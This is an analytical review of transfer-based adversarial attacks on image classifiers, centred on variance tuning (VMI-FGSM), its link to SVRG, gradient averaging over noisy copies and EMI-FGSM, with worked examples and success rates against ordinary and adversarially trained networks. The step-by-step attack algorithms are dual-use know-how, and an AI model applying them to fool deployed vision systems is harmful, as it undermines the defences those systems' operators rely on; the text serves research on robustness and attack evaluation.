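Training lowers a model's average loss over $n$ examples by adjusting its parameters $w$. Finding the exact gradient of that average takes $n$ gradient computations per step, which is too slow when $n$ is in the millions. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses the gradient for one or a few randomly chosen examples at each step. Over many random picks, these gradients average out to the exact one, but any single gradient may point well away from it. This scatter is the variance of SGD. *Variance-Reduced Methods for Machine Learning* (Gower, Schmidt and colleagues, 2020) plots an example in which SGD with a constant step size never settles at the solution and keeps moving around near it.

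The simplest way to reduce the variance is to average over more examples per step. Doubling the number of examples halves the variance but doubles the computation. Variance reduction methods get a similar benefit with less computation by reusing old gradients. Stochastic average gradient (SAG) stores the latest gradient computed for each of the $n$ examples. At each step it recomputes one of them and moves along the average of all $n$.

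Storing $n$ gradients takes too much memory for a neural network, so Johnson and Zhang, in *Accelerating Stochastic Gradient Descent using Predictive Variance Reduction*, proposed stochastic variance reduced gradient, or SVRG. Every so often, this method saves a snapshot $\tilde w$ of the parameters and computes the exact average gradient $\tilde\mu$ there. In the steps that follow, it replaces the gradient for the randomly chosen example, $\nabla\psi_i(w)$, with

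$$\nabla\psi_i(w) - \nabla\psi_i(\tilde w) + \tilde\mu.$$

Suppose there are two examples and one parameter, and the gradients at the snapshot are 3 and 1, with an average of 2. A few steps later they are 2.8 and 0.9, so the exact average is 1.85. SGD uses either 2.8 or 0.9, while SVRG uses either 2.8 − 3 + 2 = 1.8 or 0.9 − 1 + 2 = 1.9. Subtracting the old gradient removes most of what is specific to the chosen example.

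### From training to attacking

Wang and He apply this idea to attacks by analogy with training. They describe an iterative attack as SGD in which "the attacker always chooses the target model for update", where "target model" means the surrogate. They list three differences between their method and variance reduction. Their method aims at transfer, the counterpart of generalisation, rather than faster convergence. Variance reduction deals with differences among training examples, while their method uses differences among images near the one under attack, which would correspond to nearby parameter settings in training. Finally, they call their method more general because it improves both MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM.

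Most of the original justification is lost when nearby images replace training examples. In the analogy, attacking one surrogate is like training on a single example. With $n = 1$, SGD uses the same example at every step, so its gradient is exact and there is no variance to reduce. SVRG's correction would always be zero, because $\nabla\psi_1(\tilde w)$ and $\tilde\mu$ would be equal. MI-FGSM on one surrogate likewise has no randomness, and variance tuning adds some by sampling neighbours. If variance tuning improves transfer, it must do so for some reason other than removing SGD's sampling noise.

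Variance reduction fits better when the attacker has several surrogates, because the gradient then depends on which one the attacker picks. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2022) later applied it to that case in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*.

### The gradient variance

Wang and He define the gradient variance of an image as the average gradient over its neighbourhood minus the gradient at the image itself:

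$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty<\beta\epsilon}\left[\nabla_{x'} J(x',y)\right] - \nabla_x J(x,y).$$

The neighbourhood contains every image $x'$ that differs from $x$ by less than $\beta\epsilon$ at each pixel, where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget and $\beta$ sets the size of the neighbourhood relative to it. Nobody can compute the average over all these images exactly, so the attack estimates it from $N$ random ones:

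$$V(x) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla J(x+r_i,\,y) - \nabla J(x,y).$$

Each entry of the noise $r_i$ is a random number between $-\beta\epsilon$ and $\beta\epsilon$, with all values equally likely. Wang and He set $N$ to 20 and $\beta$ to 1.5. With a budget of 16, each pixel of a neighbour moves up or down by at most 24 grey levels and by 12 on average. The image under attack may already be 16 levels from the original, so a neighbour's pixel can end up 40 levels away. As with Admix's copies, this does not break the budget.

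$V(x)$ measures how far the gradient at the image departs from the typical gradient nearby. It has one entry per pixel, and each entry can be positive or negative. The name "variance" is therefore misleading, because a statistical variance is an average of squared deviations and can never be negative.

$V$ is zero if the gradient is the same everywhere in the neighbourhood. It is also zero, apart from sampling error, if the gradient changes at a steady rate, because the noise is symmetric and the increases on one side cancel the decreases on the other. $V$ is large only where the gradient changes unevenly, for example on the side of a narrow peak in the loss. The gradient there points up the peak, but most of the neighbours lie beyond the peak and have quite different gradients. I-FGSM tends to get stuck on small peaks like this.

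### The algorithm

Variance tuning can modify any attack that takes gradient steps. Applied to MI-FGSM, it gives VMI-FGSM, which runs as follows.

1. Start from the unaltered image $x_0 = x$ with a step size of 1.6. Set both the running sum $g_0$ and the stored gradient variance $v_0$ to zero.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image, $\nabla J(x_t,y)$.
3. Add the stored gradient variance $v_t$ to it, divide the result by its L1 norm, and add it to the running sum:

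$$g_{t+1} = \mu\,g_t + \frac{\nabla J(x_t,y)+v_t}{\lVert\nabla J(x_t,y)+v_t\rVert_1}.$$

4. Draw 20 random neighbours of the current image, average their gradients, and subtract the gradient from line 2. Store the result as $v_{t+1} = V(x_t)$.
5. Take a signed step along the running sum: $x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$.
6. Go back to line 2, and stop after ten steps.

The attack uses the stored $V$ in line 3 before computing a new one in line 4, so each correction comes from the previous image on the path. The first step has no correction, so it is the same as the first step of MI-FGSM.

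Each step takes 21 gradients, one at the image and 20 at its neighbours. Ten steps therefore take 210, compared with 150 for Admix. The attack never uses the last 20, because they would only correct an eleventh step.

Suppose the two-pixel image used earlier, (100, 150), has gradient (0.1, 0.9), and the average gradient over its neighbours is (−0.8, 1.0). The first step uses only the image's own gradient, so both pixels rise, giving (101.6, 151.6). The attack also stores the difference, $V$ = (−0.9, 0.1), to correct the gradient in the next step.

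At the new image, suppose the gradient is (0.4, 1.0). MI-FGSM divides it by its norm and adds it to the running sum of (0.1, 0.9), which gives about (0.39, 1.61). Both pixels rise again. VMI-FGSM first adds the stored $V$:

$$(0.4,\;1.0) + (-0.9,\;0.1) = (-0.5,\;1.1).$$

Dividing this by its norm of 1.6 gives about (−0.31, 0.69), and adding the result to the running sum gives (−0.21, 1.59). The first pixel now falls instead of rising, so the image becomes (100.0, 153.2) instead of (103.2, 153.2). Momentum can still outweigh the correction. If the first entry of the running sum had been above 0.31 before this addition, the pixel would have kept rising.

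VNI-FGSM applies variance tuning to NI-FGSM, taking the gradient in line 2 at the look-ahead point. The torchattacks library still samples the neighbours around the current image, so the look-ahead affects only one of the 21 gradients. Its code also divides by the mean absolute value instead of the L1 norm, so the look-ahead distance is not negligible.

### What the delay changes

Write $M(x)$ for the average gradient over the neighbours, so that $V(x) = M(x) - \nabla J(x)$. If the attack used the gradient variance at the current image, the corrected gradient would be

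$$\nabla J(x_t) + V(x_t) = \nabla J(x_t) + M(x_t) - \nabla J(x_t) = M(x_t).$$

The image's own gradient cancels, leaving only the average over the neighbours. The "tuned" gradient would then be the same as in ordinary gradient averaging over noisy copies, and computing the gradient at the image would be unnecessary.

The published algorithm uses the previous image's $V$, so the cancellation is incomplete:

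$$\nabla J(x_t) + V(x_{t-1}) = M(x_{t-1}) + \left[\nabla J(x_t) - \nabla J(x_{t-1})\right].$$

The attack follows the neighbours' average gradient from the previous step, plus the change in the image's own gradient since then. In the two-pixel example, the average was (−0.8, 1.0) and the gradient changed by (0.3, 0.1), which again gives (−0.5, 1.1). If the average over the second image's neighbours is (−0.7, 1.1), using the previous step's average shifts the first entry by 0.2 and leaves the second unchanged.

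This formula has the same structure as SVRG's step, with the previous image as the snapshot and the average over its neighbours in place of the exact average over the training set. But variance tuning's correction generally changes the direction of the step, as it did for the first pixel, whereas SVRG's correction averages to zero over the random choice of example and so reduces the scatter of the steps without changing their expected direction.

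Momentum removes much of what the delay leaves behind. Each gradient $\nabla J(x_t)$ enters the running sum with a plus sign at one step and a minus sign at the next. With a decay factor of 1, and if the sums in line 3 all had the same norm, these terms would cancel and leave

$$g_{t+1} \propto M(x_0) + M(x_1) + \dots + M(x_{t-1}) + \nabla J(x_t).$$

If the norms were constant, the attack at the tenth step would follow the sum of nine neighbourhood averages and a single gradient from the image itself. In practice the norms vary, so some of the earlier gradients remain, but VMI-FGSM is still much closer to averaging over noisy copies than its single-step formula suggests.

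Descriptions of the method differ on the delay. The 2021 algorithm includes it, and Wang and He wrote $V(x_{t-1})$ in their October 2021 slides. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues has the same first author, but its formula uses $V(x_t)$ and its neighbourhood has a radius of $\epsilon$ instead of $1.5\epsilon$. Taken literally, this version reduces exactly to an average over noisy copies.

The torchattacks and ares libraries both keep the delay. But ares adds each round of noise to the previous neighbour instead of to the current image, so the neighbours drift away from the image. With the 2021 settings, the typical displacement of a pixel (its standard deviation) would grow from 14 grey levels at the first neighbour to 62 at the twentieth. Results from different implementations may therefore come from different attacks.

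### The results of 2021

Wang and He used the test described earlier. The table lists their success rates (%) with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, next to the rates already given for SIM and Admix. Every attack in it fooled the surrogate on every image.

| | MI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM | VNI-FGSM | SIM | Admix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients per step | 1 | 21 | 21 | 5 | 15 |
| Inception-v4 | 43.6 | 71.7 | 76.5 | 69.4 | 82.6 |
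| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 42.4 | 68.1 | 74.9 | 67.3 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 35.7 | 60.2 | 66.0 | 62.7 | 75.2 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3, first | 13.1 | 32.8 | 35.0 | 32.5 | 39.0 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3, second | 12.8 | 31.2 | 32.8 | 30.7 | 39.2 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 | 6.2 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 17.3 | 19.2 |

Variance tuning raises the success rate of MI-FGSM from 43.6% to 71.7% against Inception-v4, and from 13.1% to 32.8% against the first adversarially trained network. Across the four surrogates, the average gain ranges from 18.1 points (ResNet-101) to 26.1 points (Inception-v3) against the three ordinary victims, and from 16.5 to 24.2 points against the adversarially trained networks.

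These gains are over a baseline that computes one gradient per step. SIM computes five and does about as well as VMI-FGSM against every victim. The largest difference between them is 2.5 points, in SIM's favour, against ResNet-101. Admix computes 15 gradients per step and does better against all six victims than both versions of variance tuning, which compute 21. On these figures, an attacker who wanted a single addition to MI-FGSM had little reason to choose variance tuning.

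VNI-FGSM beats VMI-FGSM against ordinary victims in all twelve comparisons across the four surrogates. Against adversarially trained networks, the look-ahead makes little difference, ranging from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 2.2 points.

### Combining it with input transformations

An attacker can combine variance tuning with input transformations by transforming the image and its neighbours before taking their gradients. Wang and He report that adding variance tuning to attacks that use DIM, TIM or SIM generally raises success rates by 10 to 30 points. They then added it to all three at once. The success rates (%) below are again for Inception-v3 as the surrogate and include the corresponding Admix combination for comparison.

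| Network tested | SIM + DIM + TIM | The same with variance tuning | Admix + DIM + TIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 85.4 | 88.6 | 89.0 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 80.6 | 86.7 | 87.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.0 | 82.9 | 83.1 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3, first | 64.1 | 78.6 | 72.2 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3, second | 62.1 | 76.2 | 71.1 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 | 45.2 | 64.7 | 52.4 |

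Against ordinary victims, the average gain from variance tuning falls from 26.1 points to 5.4 when the attack already uses the three transformations. This may be partly because less room remains for improvement. Against adversarially trained networks, the gain is 16.0 points, almost the same as without the transformations. With the other three surrogates, however, the gain against these networks falls from about 20 points or more to between 6.4 and 8.8.

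The results for the Admix combination come from a separate paper, but the comparison is reasonable because the two papers' success rates for SIM with DIM and TIM differ by less than two points. The two combinations succeed equally often against ordinary models, but variance tuning's success rate is 5 to 12 points higher against adversarially trained ones. Variance tuning also requires far more computation. If the attack applies SIM's five scales to the image and to all 20 neighbours, it computes 105 gradients per step, seven times as many as Admix.

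With all four ordinary networks as surrogates, adding variance tuning to MI-FGSM raises its success rate against the first adversarially trained network from 39.4% to 67.6%. The gain is smaller when the attack already uses the three transformations, from 91.3% to 93.6%. The strongest attack adds the look-ahead as well and reaches 95.5%, 94.5% and 92.3% against the three adversarially trained networks.

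Wang and He tried the same examples on nine further defences, where the look-ahead version averages 90.1%. They write in the abstract that this improves on the best earlier attack "by 85.1%", but in their results table 85.1% is that attack's average score, so the improvement is 5.0 percentage points. The 6.6 points they give elsewhere are the gain over a weaker baseline, the same combination with look-ahead but without variance tuning, which averages 83.5%.

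The 90.1% is not comparable with the Admix combination's average of 83.3% over nine defences, because the two tests did not use the same defences. The Admix test included an adversarially trained version of randomised smoothing, which was its hardest defence. Wang and He instead included ComDefend, a filter that compresses the image before classification, and their attack succeeded against it on 97.4% of images.

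It is also unclear which network was behind that filter. The paper names an adversarially trained Inception-v3, but Wang and He list a ResNet-101 on their code page. If this is the ResNet-101 among the four surrogates, the attacker had access to the network that ComDefend was protecting. Leaving ComDefend out lowers the average only to 89.2%.

With Inception-v3 as the only surrogate, the averages over the nine defences differ between the conference paper and the poster. The paper has 66.5% for the combination with variance tuning and 67.0% when it also uses the look-ahead. Wang and He's conference poster, *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by Variance Tuning*, has 68.2% and 68.7%.

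The difference between the conference paper and the poster comes entirely from one defence, a network that cleans up images before classification. Against this defence, the attack without look-ahead has a success rate of 45.2% in the conference paper and 60.2% in the poster. The baseline's rate is also higher in the poster, by almost as much, so variance tuning adds 13.5 points in the conference paper and 13.6 in the poster.

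### How wide a neighbourhood, and how many neighbours?

Wang and He varied $\beta$ and $N$ separately, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and no input transformations. As with Admix, they plotted the results without listing the values, and they chose the settings using the same victim models on which they report results.

Wang and He held $N$ at 20 and tried values of $\beta$ from 0 to 3. Transfer was lowest at $\beta = 0$, where every neighbour is the image itself, so $V$ is zero and the attack is MI-FGSM. It improved markedly at $\beta = 0.2$, which changes each pixel by at most 3.2 grey levels. Transfer peaked at $\beta = 1.5$ against ordinary networks but was still rising there against adversarially trained ones, so a larger $\beta$ may work better against the latter. They chose 1.5 as a compromise.

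With $\beta$ held at 1.5, transfer rose sharply as the number of neighbours $N$ increased from 0 to 20, but only slowly from 20 to 500. The second increase cuts the sampling variance of the average by a factor of 25, so random error in estimating $V$ evidently reduces transfer only slightly at $N = 20$.

However, they tested nothing between 0 and 20 neighbours, the range that matters most for computing time, so their results do not show whether five or ten would give most of the benefit. The default is five in the torchattacks library and ten in ares. With five neighbours, VMI-FGSM needs six gradients per step, close to the five that SIM needs.

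## Is variance tuning more than an average of gradients over noisy copies?

If variance tuning differs from an ordinary average over noisy copies only by a delay of one step, an attacker who skips the tuning and averages as many gradients should do about as well. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* compares the two and reports that the plain average did better. Interpreting that result requires knowing how averaging affects an attack. The number of copies and their distance from the image both matter, and the two are easy to confuse.

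### The general form

Attacks with gradient averaging replace the gradient at the image with

$$\bar g(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x J(T_i(x),\,y),$$

where $T_i$ is the transformation that produces the $i$-th copy. The attacks differ in their transformations and in the number of copies, which sets their cost.

| Attack | Copies $T_i(x)$ | Gradients per step | Gradients in ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
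| MI-FGSM | the image itself | 1 | 10 |
| SIM | $x/2^i$, five scales | 5 | 50 |
| Admix | $(x+0.2\,x'_k)/2^i$, three add-in images at five scales | 15 | 150 |
| Variance tuning | the image itself and 20 noisy copies $x+r_i$ | 21 | 210 |

Because of its one-step delay, variance tuning fits the formula only approximately.

The average of several gradients is the gradient of the average loss. So $\bar g$ estimates the gradient of

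$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[J(T(x),\,y)\right],$$

which is the loss averaged over every copy that the transformation could produce. An attack with averaging therefore maximises $F$ instead of $J$. The number of copies determines how accurately the attacker knows the slope of $F$, and the transformation determines what $F$ is. SIM has no randomness, so $F$ is simply the mean of five losses and its gradient is exact. Admix and variance tuning draw their copies at random, so they have to estimate it.

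### More copies or wider noise

Averaging the gradients over $N$ independent random copies gives $1/N$ times the variance of a single gradient. The typical error therefore shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt N$, about 4.5 for 20 copies, but $F$ doesn't change as copies are added.

Widening the noise does change $F$. Suppose each entry of the noise $r$ is uniform between $-\rho$ and $\rho$. If the loss is smooth, a Taylor expansion around $x$ gives

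$$J(x+r) \approx J(x) + \sum_i r_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i} + \frac12\sum_{i,j} r_i r_j\,\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}.$$

The first sum averages to zero because the noise is symmetric. In the second, the terms for two different pixels also average to zero because their noise is independent. Only the squares remain, and $r_i^2$ averages to $\rho^2/3$. This leaves

$$F(x) \approx J(x) + \frac{\rho^2}{6}\,\Delta J(x),$$

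where the Laplacian $\Delta J$ is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each pixel value. It is negative at a peak and positive at the bottom of a dip, so smoothing lowers peaks and raises dips. For small widths the effect grows with the square of the width. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the factor is $\sigma^2/2$ instead of $\rho^2/6$.

The same expansion gives an approximate formula for the gradient variance: $V(x) \approx (\rho^2/6)\,\nabla\Delta J(x)$.

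A loss with a single variable shows how the two effects differ:

$$J(u) = u + 0.3\sin(20u),\qquad J'(u) = 1 + 6\cos(20u).$$

This loss rises steadily but has a ripple on it. At $u = \pi/20$ the slope is −5, so an attacker who follows the gradient there lowers $u$, although the loss rises in the long run as $u$ increases. Now average the slope over a window of half-width $\pi/20$ around the same point, which runs from 0 to $\pi/10$. The mean slope is the rise across the window divided by its length:

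$$\frac{J(\pi/10)-J(0)}{\pi/10} = +1.$$

The window covers exactly one ripple, so the ripple cancels and only the steady rise remains.

An attacker who samples the window at random gets an estimate of the mean slope, +1. A single sample has a negative slope 45% of the time. The average of 20 samples is negative about 15% of the time, and the average of 100 about 1% of the time. More samples help here because the window is wide enough. If its half-width were only $\pi/80$, the mean slope would be −4.40, and more samples would bring the estimate closer to that wrong value.

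The Laplacian approximation works for the narrow window, where it gives −4.38. For the wide window it gives +4.87, almost five times the true value of +1, because it extrapolates from the derivatives at one point and the ripple reverses before the edge of the window.

The approximation also fails for networks with kinks. Many image classifiers, including Inception-v3, use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. As the image changes, the signals in such a network follow straight lines that meet at kinks, where the slope changes abruptly. A simple function of this kind is $J(u) = |u|$, whose second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it is undefined. At $u = \rho/4$, the approximation therefore predicts that averaging leaves the slope at 1. But five eighths of the window lie to the right of the kink,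 where the slope is 1, and three eighths lie to the left, where it is −1, so the mean slope is 1/4.

The loss of a real network still has some curvature within each piece, because the steps that turn the network's outputs into probabilities and then into a loss are smooth. But second derivatives at the image contain no information about the kinks around it, and noise of up to 24 grey levels on every pixel probably crosses many of them. The relation between $\bar g$ and $F$ doesn't depend on the approximation, and it holds for a loss with kinks as long as the loss has no jumps.

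### Averaging over Gaussian noise in 2018

The earliest transfer attack built on this idea appears to be the one that Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, proposed three years before variance tuning. They called it the variance-reduced attack. At every step it adds Gaussian noise to the current image $m$ times, averages the gradients of the noisy copies, and moves by the sign of the average:

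$$G_t = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla J(x_t+\xi_i,\,y),\qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\{x_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(G_t)\}.$$

In most of its original experiments, the attack that averages gradients over noisy copies used 20 copies and noise with a standard deviation of 15 grey levels. Variance tuning also uses 20 noisy copies, with uniform noise of up to 24 levels, which has a standard deviation of 13.9. Both attacks therefore take the same number of samples from almost the same neighbourhood. Wang and He did not include the gradient-averaging attack in their 2021 tests.

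In 2018, Wu and colleagues took the idea of averaging gradients over noisy copies from SmoothGrad, a 2017 technique that does this to produce clearer maps of the pixels that influence a classifier. They also drew on research into "shattered gradients", which found that the gradients of deep networks can be very noisy. They note the similarity to expectation over transformation, which maximises an average like $F$. Athalye and Sutskever introduced that method in 2017 to make adversarial examples survive changes to the input. Two other groups had recently used local averaging in white-box attacks.

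They hypothesized that the loss has a similar broad shape across accurate networks, but that the surrogate's gradient also contains local fluctuations that hurt transfer. In the first of two tests, they measured the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Averaging the surrogate's gradient over noisy copies raised the similarity, and more copies raised it further. This held for two similar networks (VGG-13 and VGG-16) and for two different ones (DenseNet-121 and VGG-13).

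The second test split a ResNet-34's gradient for a single photograph into the averaged direction and a remainder at right angles to it. A small change in either direction made the ResNet-34 misclassify the photograph. A small change in the averaged direction also made the victim model, a DenseNet-121, misclassify it, but even a large change along the remainder did not affect the DenseNet-121's answer.

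Wu and colleagues also compared the variance-reduced attack with I-FGSM, allowing each 100 gradient computations per image and a perturbation budget of 15. I-FGSM took 100 steps of one grey level, and the variance-reduced attack took five steps of five levels, with 20 copies per step. The variance-reduced attack had the higher success rate in all 20 pairs of surrogate and victim. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and ResNet-152 as the victim, its success rate was 80.6%, compared with 50.1% for I-FGSM. With VGG-13 as the surrogate and the same victim, the rates were 33.5% and 14.3%.

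The two attacks also differ in the number and size of their steps, so noise might not be the only cause. An earlier experiment in the same paper helps to separate these effects because it ran I-FGSM for five steps of five levels, though perhaps on different photographs. From DenseNet-121 to VGG-13, this attack succeeded on 58.7% of images with five gradients. Using 100 gradients for smaller steps gave 62.2%, and using them for noisy copies gave 82.2%. In the opposite direction, the three rates were 15.9%, 24.1% and 49.2%. With 100 gradients, averaging over noise therefore raised the success rate much more than taking more steps did.

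Their comparison with momentum was less even because the attacks that averaged over noise computed 20 times as many gradients as momentum alone, although all three attacks took five steps. From ResNet-18 to DenseNet-121, momentum reached 65.6%, noise averaging 73.1% and the two together 86.5%.

Finally, they varied the number of copies and the width of the noise in a single-step attack. Success kept rising with the number of copies. It rose to a peak and then fell as the noise widened, with the best standard deviation at about 15 for ResNet-18 and 20 for DenseNet-161. This fits the distinction between the two effects, because extra copies only make the estimate of the slope more accurate, while wider noise makes $F$ resemble the loss around the image less.

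### EMI-FGSM samples along the previous gradient

In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced EMI-FGSM, an attack that places the copies on a straight line instead of using noise to move them in random directions. The same group published Admix and variance tuning that year.

They suspected that the accumulated momentum, which NI-FGSM follows when it looks ahead, contains too much old information to be the best direction, and tried the gradient of the previous step instead. They called this version PI-FGSM. It still computes one gradient per step. EMI-FGSM averages over several points along the same direction, on both sides of the image:

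$$\bar g_t = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla J(x_t + c_i\,\bar g_{t-1},\,y).$$

The attack then uses $\bar g_t$ in MI-FGSM in place of the single gradient. Wang and colleagues set $N$ to 11 and spaced the coefficients $c_i$ evenly from −7 to 7, so the sixth point is the image itself. The first step has no previous gradient, so all eleven points coincide with the image. Later steps smooth the loss along one line, whereas random noise smooths it in every direction. Few points are enough to sample one line, as transfer rose quickly up to 11 points and slowly after that.

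The success rates (%) below were measured with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The variance tuning rates come from a separate paper, but the MI-FGSM rates in the two papers differ by less than one percentage point.

| | MI-FGSM | PI-FGSM | EMI-FGSM | Variance tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients per step | 1 | 1 | 11 | 21 |
| Inception-v4 | 44.5 | 60.2 | 72.7 | 71.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 42.0 | 59.1 | 69.9 | 68.1 |
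| ResNet-101 | 36.3 | 49.0 | 59.5 | 60.2 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3, first | 13.4 | 14.9 | 20.3 | 32.8 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3, second | 13.7 | 14.6 | 19.9 | 31.2 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 10.9 | 17.5 |

EMI-FGSM matches variance tuning against ordinary networks with about half the gradients, but falls far behind against adversarially trained ones. That gap nearly disappears when both attacks also use DIM, TIM and SIM. The EMI combination then has success rates of 94.1% against Inception-v4 and 78.9% against the first adversarially trained network, compared with 88.6% and 78.6% for variance tuning. Because SIM uses five scales at every point, the EMI combination needs 55 gradients per step and variance tuning needs 105.

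PI-FGSM outperforms MI-FGSM without requiring additional gradients, but this gain may be specific to this test. TA-Bench, the benchmark from *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks*, compared MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and PI-FGSM on ten newer and older surrogates. The victims' average accuracy under attack was 87.64%, 87.79% and 87.64% respectively, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the direction of sampling matters. ENI-FGSM, a variant of their attack that samples points along the accumulated momentum, transferred considerably less well than the version that samples along the previous gradient. They conclude that momentum is a poor guide to the neighbourhood of the image. But their formulas divide the momentum by an L1 norm and not the previous gradient, so the two versions probably also sample at different distances from the image.

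Another variant, ERI-FGSM, takes a plain average of gradients over copies of the image with random noise added. It did considerably worse than EMI-FGSM against ordinary networks but slightly better against adversarially trained ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that noisy copies may resemble the examples used in adversarial training.

This experiment is a poor test of noise averaging in general, because the noise in ERI-FGSM is only one step wide and moves each pixel by at most 1.6 grey levels, compared with 24 in variance tuning. When Wang and He varied the width of the noise in variance tuning, transfer to ordinary networks was still improving well beyond 1.6 grey levels. The result against adversarially trained networks is more informative, because random noise did slightly better there even at this width.

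The division is similar but not identical in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate. EMI-FGSM succeeds more often than variance tuning against three other convolutional networks (for example, 84.7% to 70.8% against VGG-16), but less often against a standard vision transformer (25.2% to 31.9%). Against a model with ordinary adversarial training, the two are close, at 43.6% for EMI-FGSM and 41.9% for variance tuning.

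### The control experiment of 2023

TA-Bench compares variance tuning directly with a plain average over noisy copies. The plain version adds uniform noise to the current image, computes a gradient for each copy, and steps along the mean. It computes 20 gradients per step, the number that the benchmark's paper also gives for variance tuning. (The original algorithm needs one more, at the image itself.)

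The test uses 5,000 ImageNet photographs that every victim classifies correctly and ten surrogates: five convolutional networks, four vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention. Each surrogate's adversarial examples are tested on the other nine networks, which resize and crop the images as they would in normal use. Attacks have a perturbation budget of 8 and run for 100 steps of one grey level.

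Victims classified fewer images correctly under the plain average than under variance tuning, when the results were averaged over the ten surrogates. The benchmark's paper plots these results without printing the values. The order was the same when the budget limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of the largest change to a pixel.

Two other attacks that average gradients over altered copies also did worse than a plain average over the same kind of copies. One randomly drops patches of the perturbation, and the other scales the image and adds noise. The paper concludes that the altered copies and the averaging may account for most of the attacks' success, rather than the mechanisms the attacks are named for.

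The ripple example suggests why a plain average could be better than variance tuning. The averaging window covers exactly one ripple, so the average slope is +1 wherever the attacker stands. Variance tuning adds to this average the change in slope at the attacker's own position since the previous step, which can bring back part of the fluctuation that averaging removed. In the 2021 settings, one step is a fifteenth of the noise's half-width, and a step of that relative size can change the slope in the example by up to 1.25. The corrected slope therefore varies between −0.25 and 2.25 and is negative at about a fifth of all positions.

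Momentum would cancel most of these changes over several steps, as the earlier formula for the running sum shows. The benchmark's description of this comparison doesn't mention momentum. If the attacks ran without it, the control tested variance tuning in the form the delay harms most, and the plain average's lead might be smaller in VMI-FGSM, which uses momentum.

The two attacks also use noise of different widths. Variance tuning kept its original setting of 1.5 times the budget, which is 12 grey levels here, while the plain average used 8. Part of the difference between the two attacks could therefore come from the width instead of the tuning. The difference in width doesn't obviously favour the plain average, because Wang and He found 1.5 to be the best setting against ordinary networks. But they used a budget of 16 and ten steps, and the best width may be different with a budget of 8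 and 100 steps.

A more serious limit is that none of the ten victim networks in the comparison is adversarially trained. In 2021, variance tuning had its clearest advantage over other methods against adversarially trained networks. The benchmark attacks three such networks elsewhere, but not with variance tuning or its plain counterpart.

Even so, the control result agrees with the algebra, and no experiment described here shows variance tuning beating a plain average of the same number of gradients. The best-supported explanation for the gains reported in 2021 is that variance tuning averages 20 gradients over wide noise.

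### Noise without extra gradients

TA-Bench also tested replacing the image with a single noisy copy at each step. This attack computes as many gradients as plain I-FGSM, so the test separates the effect of noise from that of computing more gradients. The average accuracy of the victims fell from 91.58% to 89.32%, and it fell for each of the ten surrogates. The largest drop, from 88.32% to 82.78%, was for ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network.

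Noise therefore helps a little even without averaging within a step. The attack still maximises the smoothed loss $F$, but with a poor estimate of its slope at each step. Since every step draws new noise, some of the errors cancel over the 100 steps. Momentum alone lowered the accuracy further, to 87.64%, also without extra computation.

The 2026 benchmark doesn't settle this question. Wang and colleagues repeat the original explanation, that variance tuning improves transfer by stabilising the updates, but none of the 27 gradient-based attacks they compare is a plain average over noisy copies. The attacks also compute different numbers of gradients per step, so they aren't compared at equal computation. Wang and colleagues' more general conclusion, that using the gradients of several points around the current image helps, is compatible with the 2023 control. They also acknowledge that many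 recent attacks gain transferability by computing more gradients, and recommend that future papers report the amount of computation.

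## Why would averaging over altered images help a perturbation transfer?

Averaging gradients over altered copies makes the attack increase a smoothed version of the surrogate's loss. Researchers have offered four explanations for why this might help the perturbation fool a different network. The copies may act like several models, or averaging over them may move the image towards decision boundaries, lead it to a flat part of the loss surface, or help the attack balance flatness against a high loss. These explanations overlap, and most experiments fit more than one.

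### One surrogate as several models

The oldest explanation is Lin and colleagues' idea of model augmentation, which treats the surrogate combined with each transformation as a separate network. If this is right, altered copies should help more when their gradients differ, so near-duplicates should add little, and adding a second network should still help more than adding another copy.

A simple model shows why. Suppose the gradient at each copy has three parts at right angles to one another. One part, of length 1, points the same way as the victim's gradient. Another, of length $b$, is peculiar to the surrogate and identical for every copy. The last, of length $e$, varies independently from copy to copy. The cosine similarity between the average of $N$ such gradients and the victim's direction is then about

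$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+b^2+e^2/N}}.$$

With $b=1$ and $e=3$, it is 0.30 for one copy and 0.64 for 20. More copies never raise it above 0.71, because every copy's gradient contains the same surrogate-specific part. Averaging over a second network as well would shrink that part.

The altered copies all pass through the same weights, so Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, look for useful differences in how the surrogate's first layers respond to them. Their attack stretches some blocks of the image and shrinks others, then tilts the whole image in perspective. They expect copies to help transfer if the first layers respond differently to each one and a network of another design shows similar differences.

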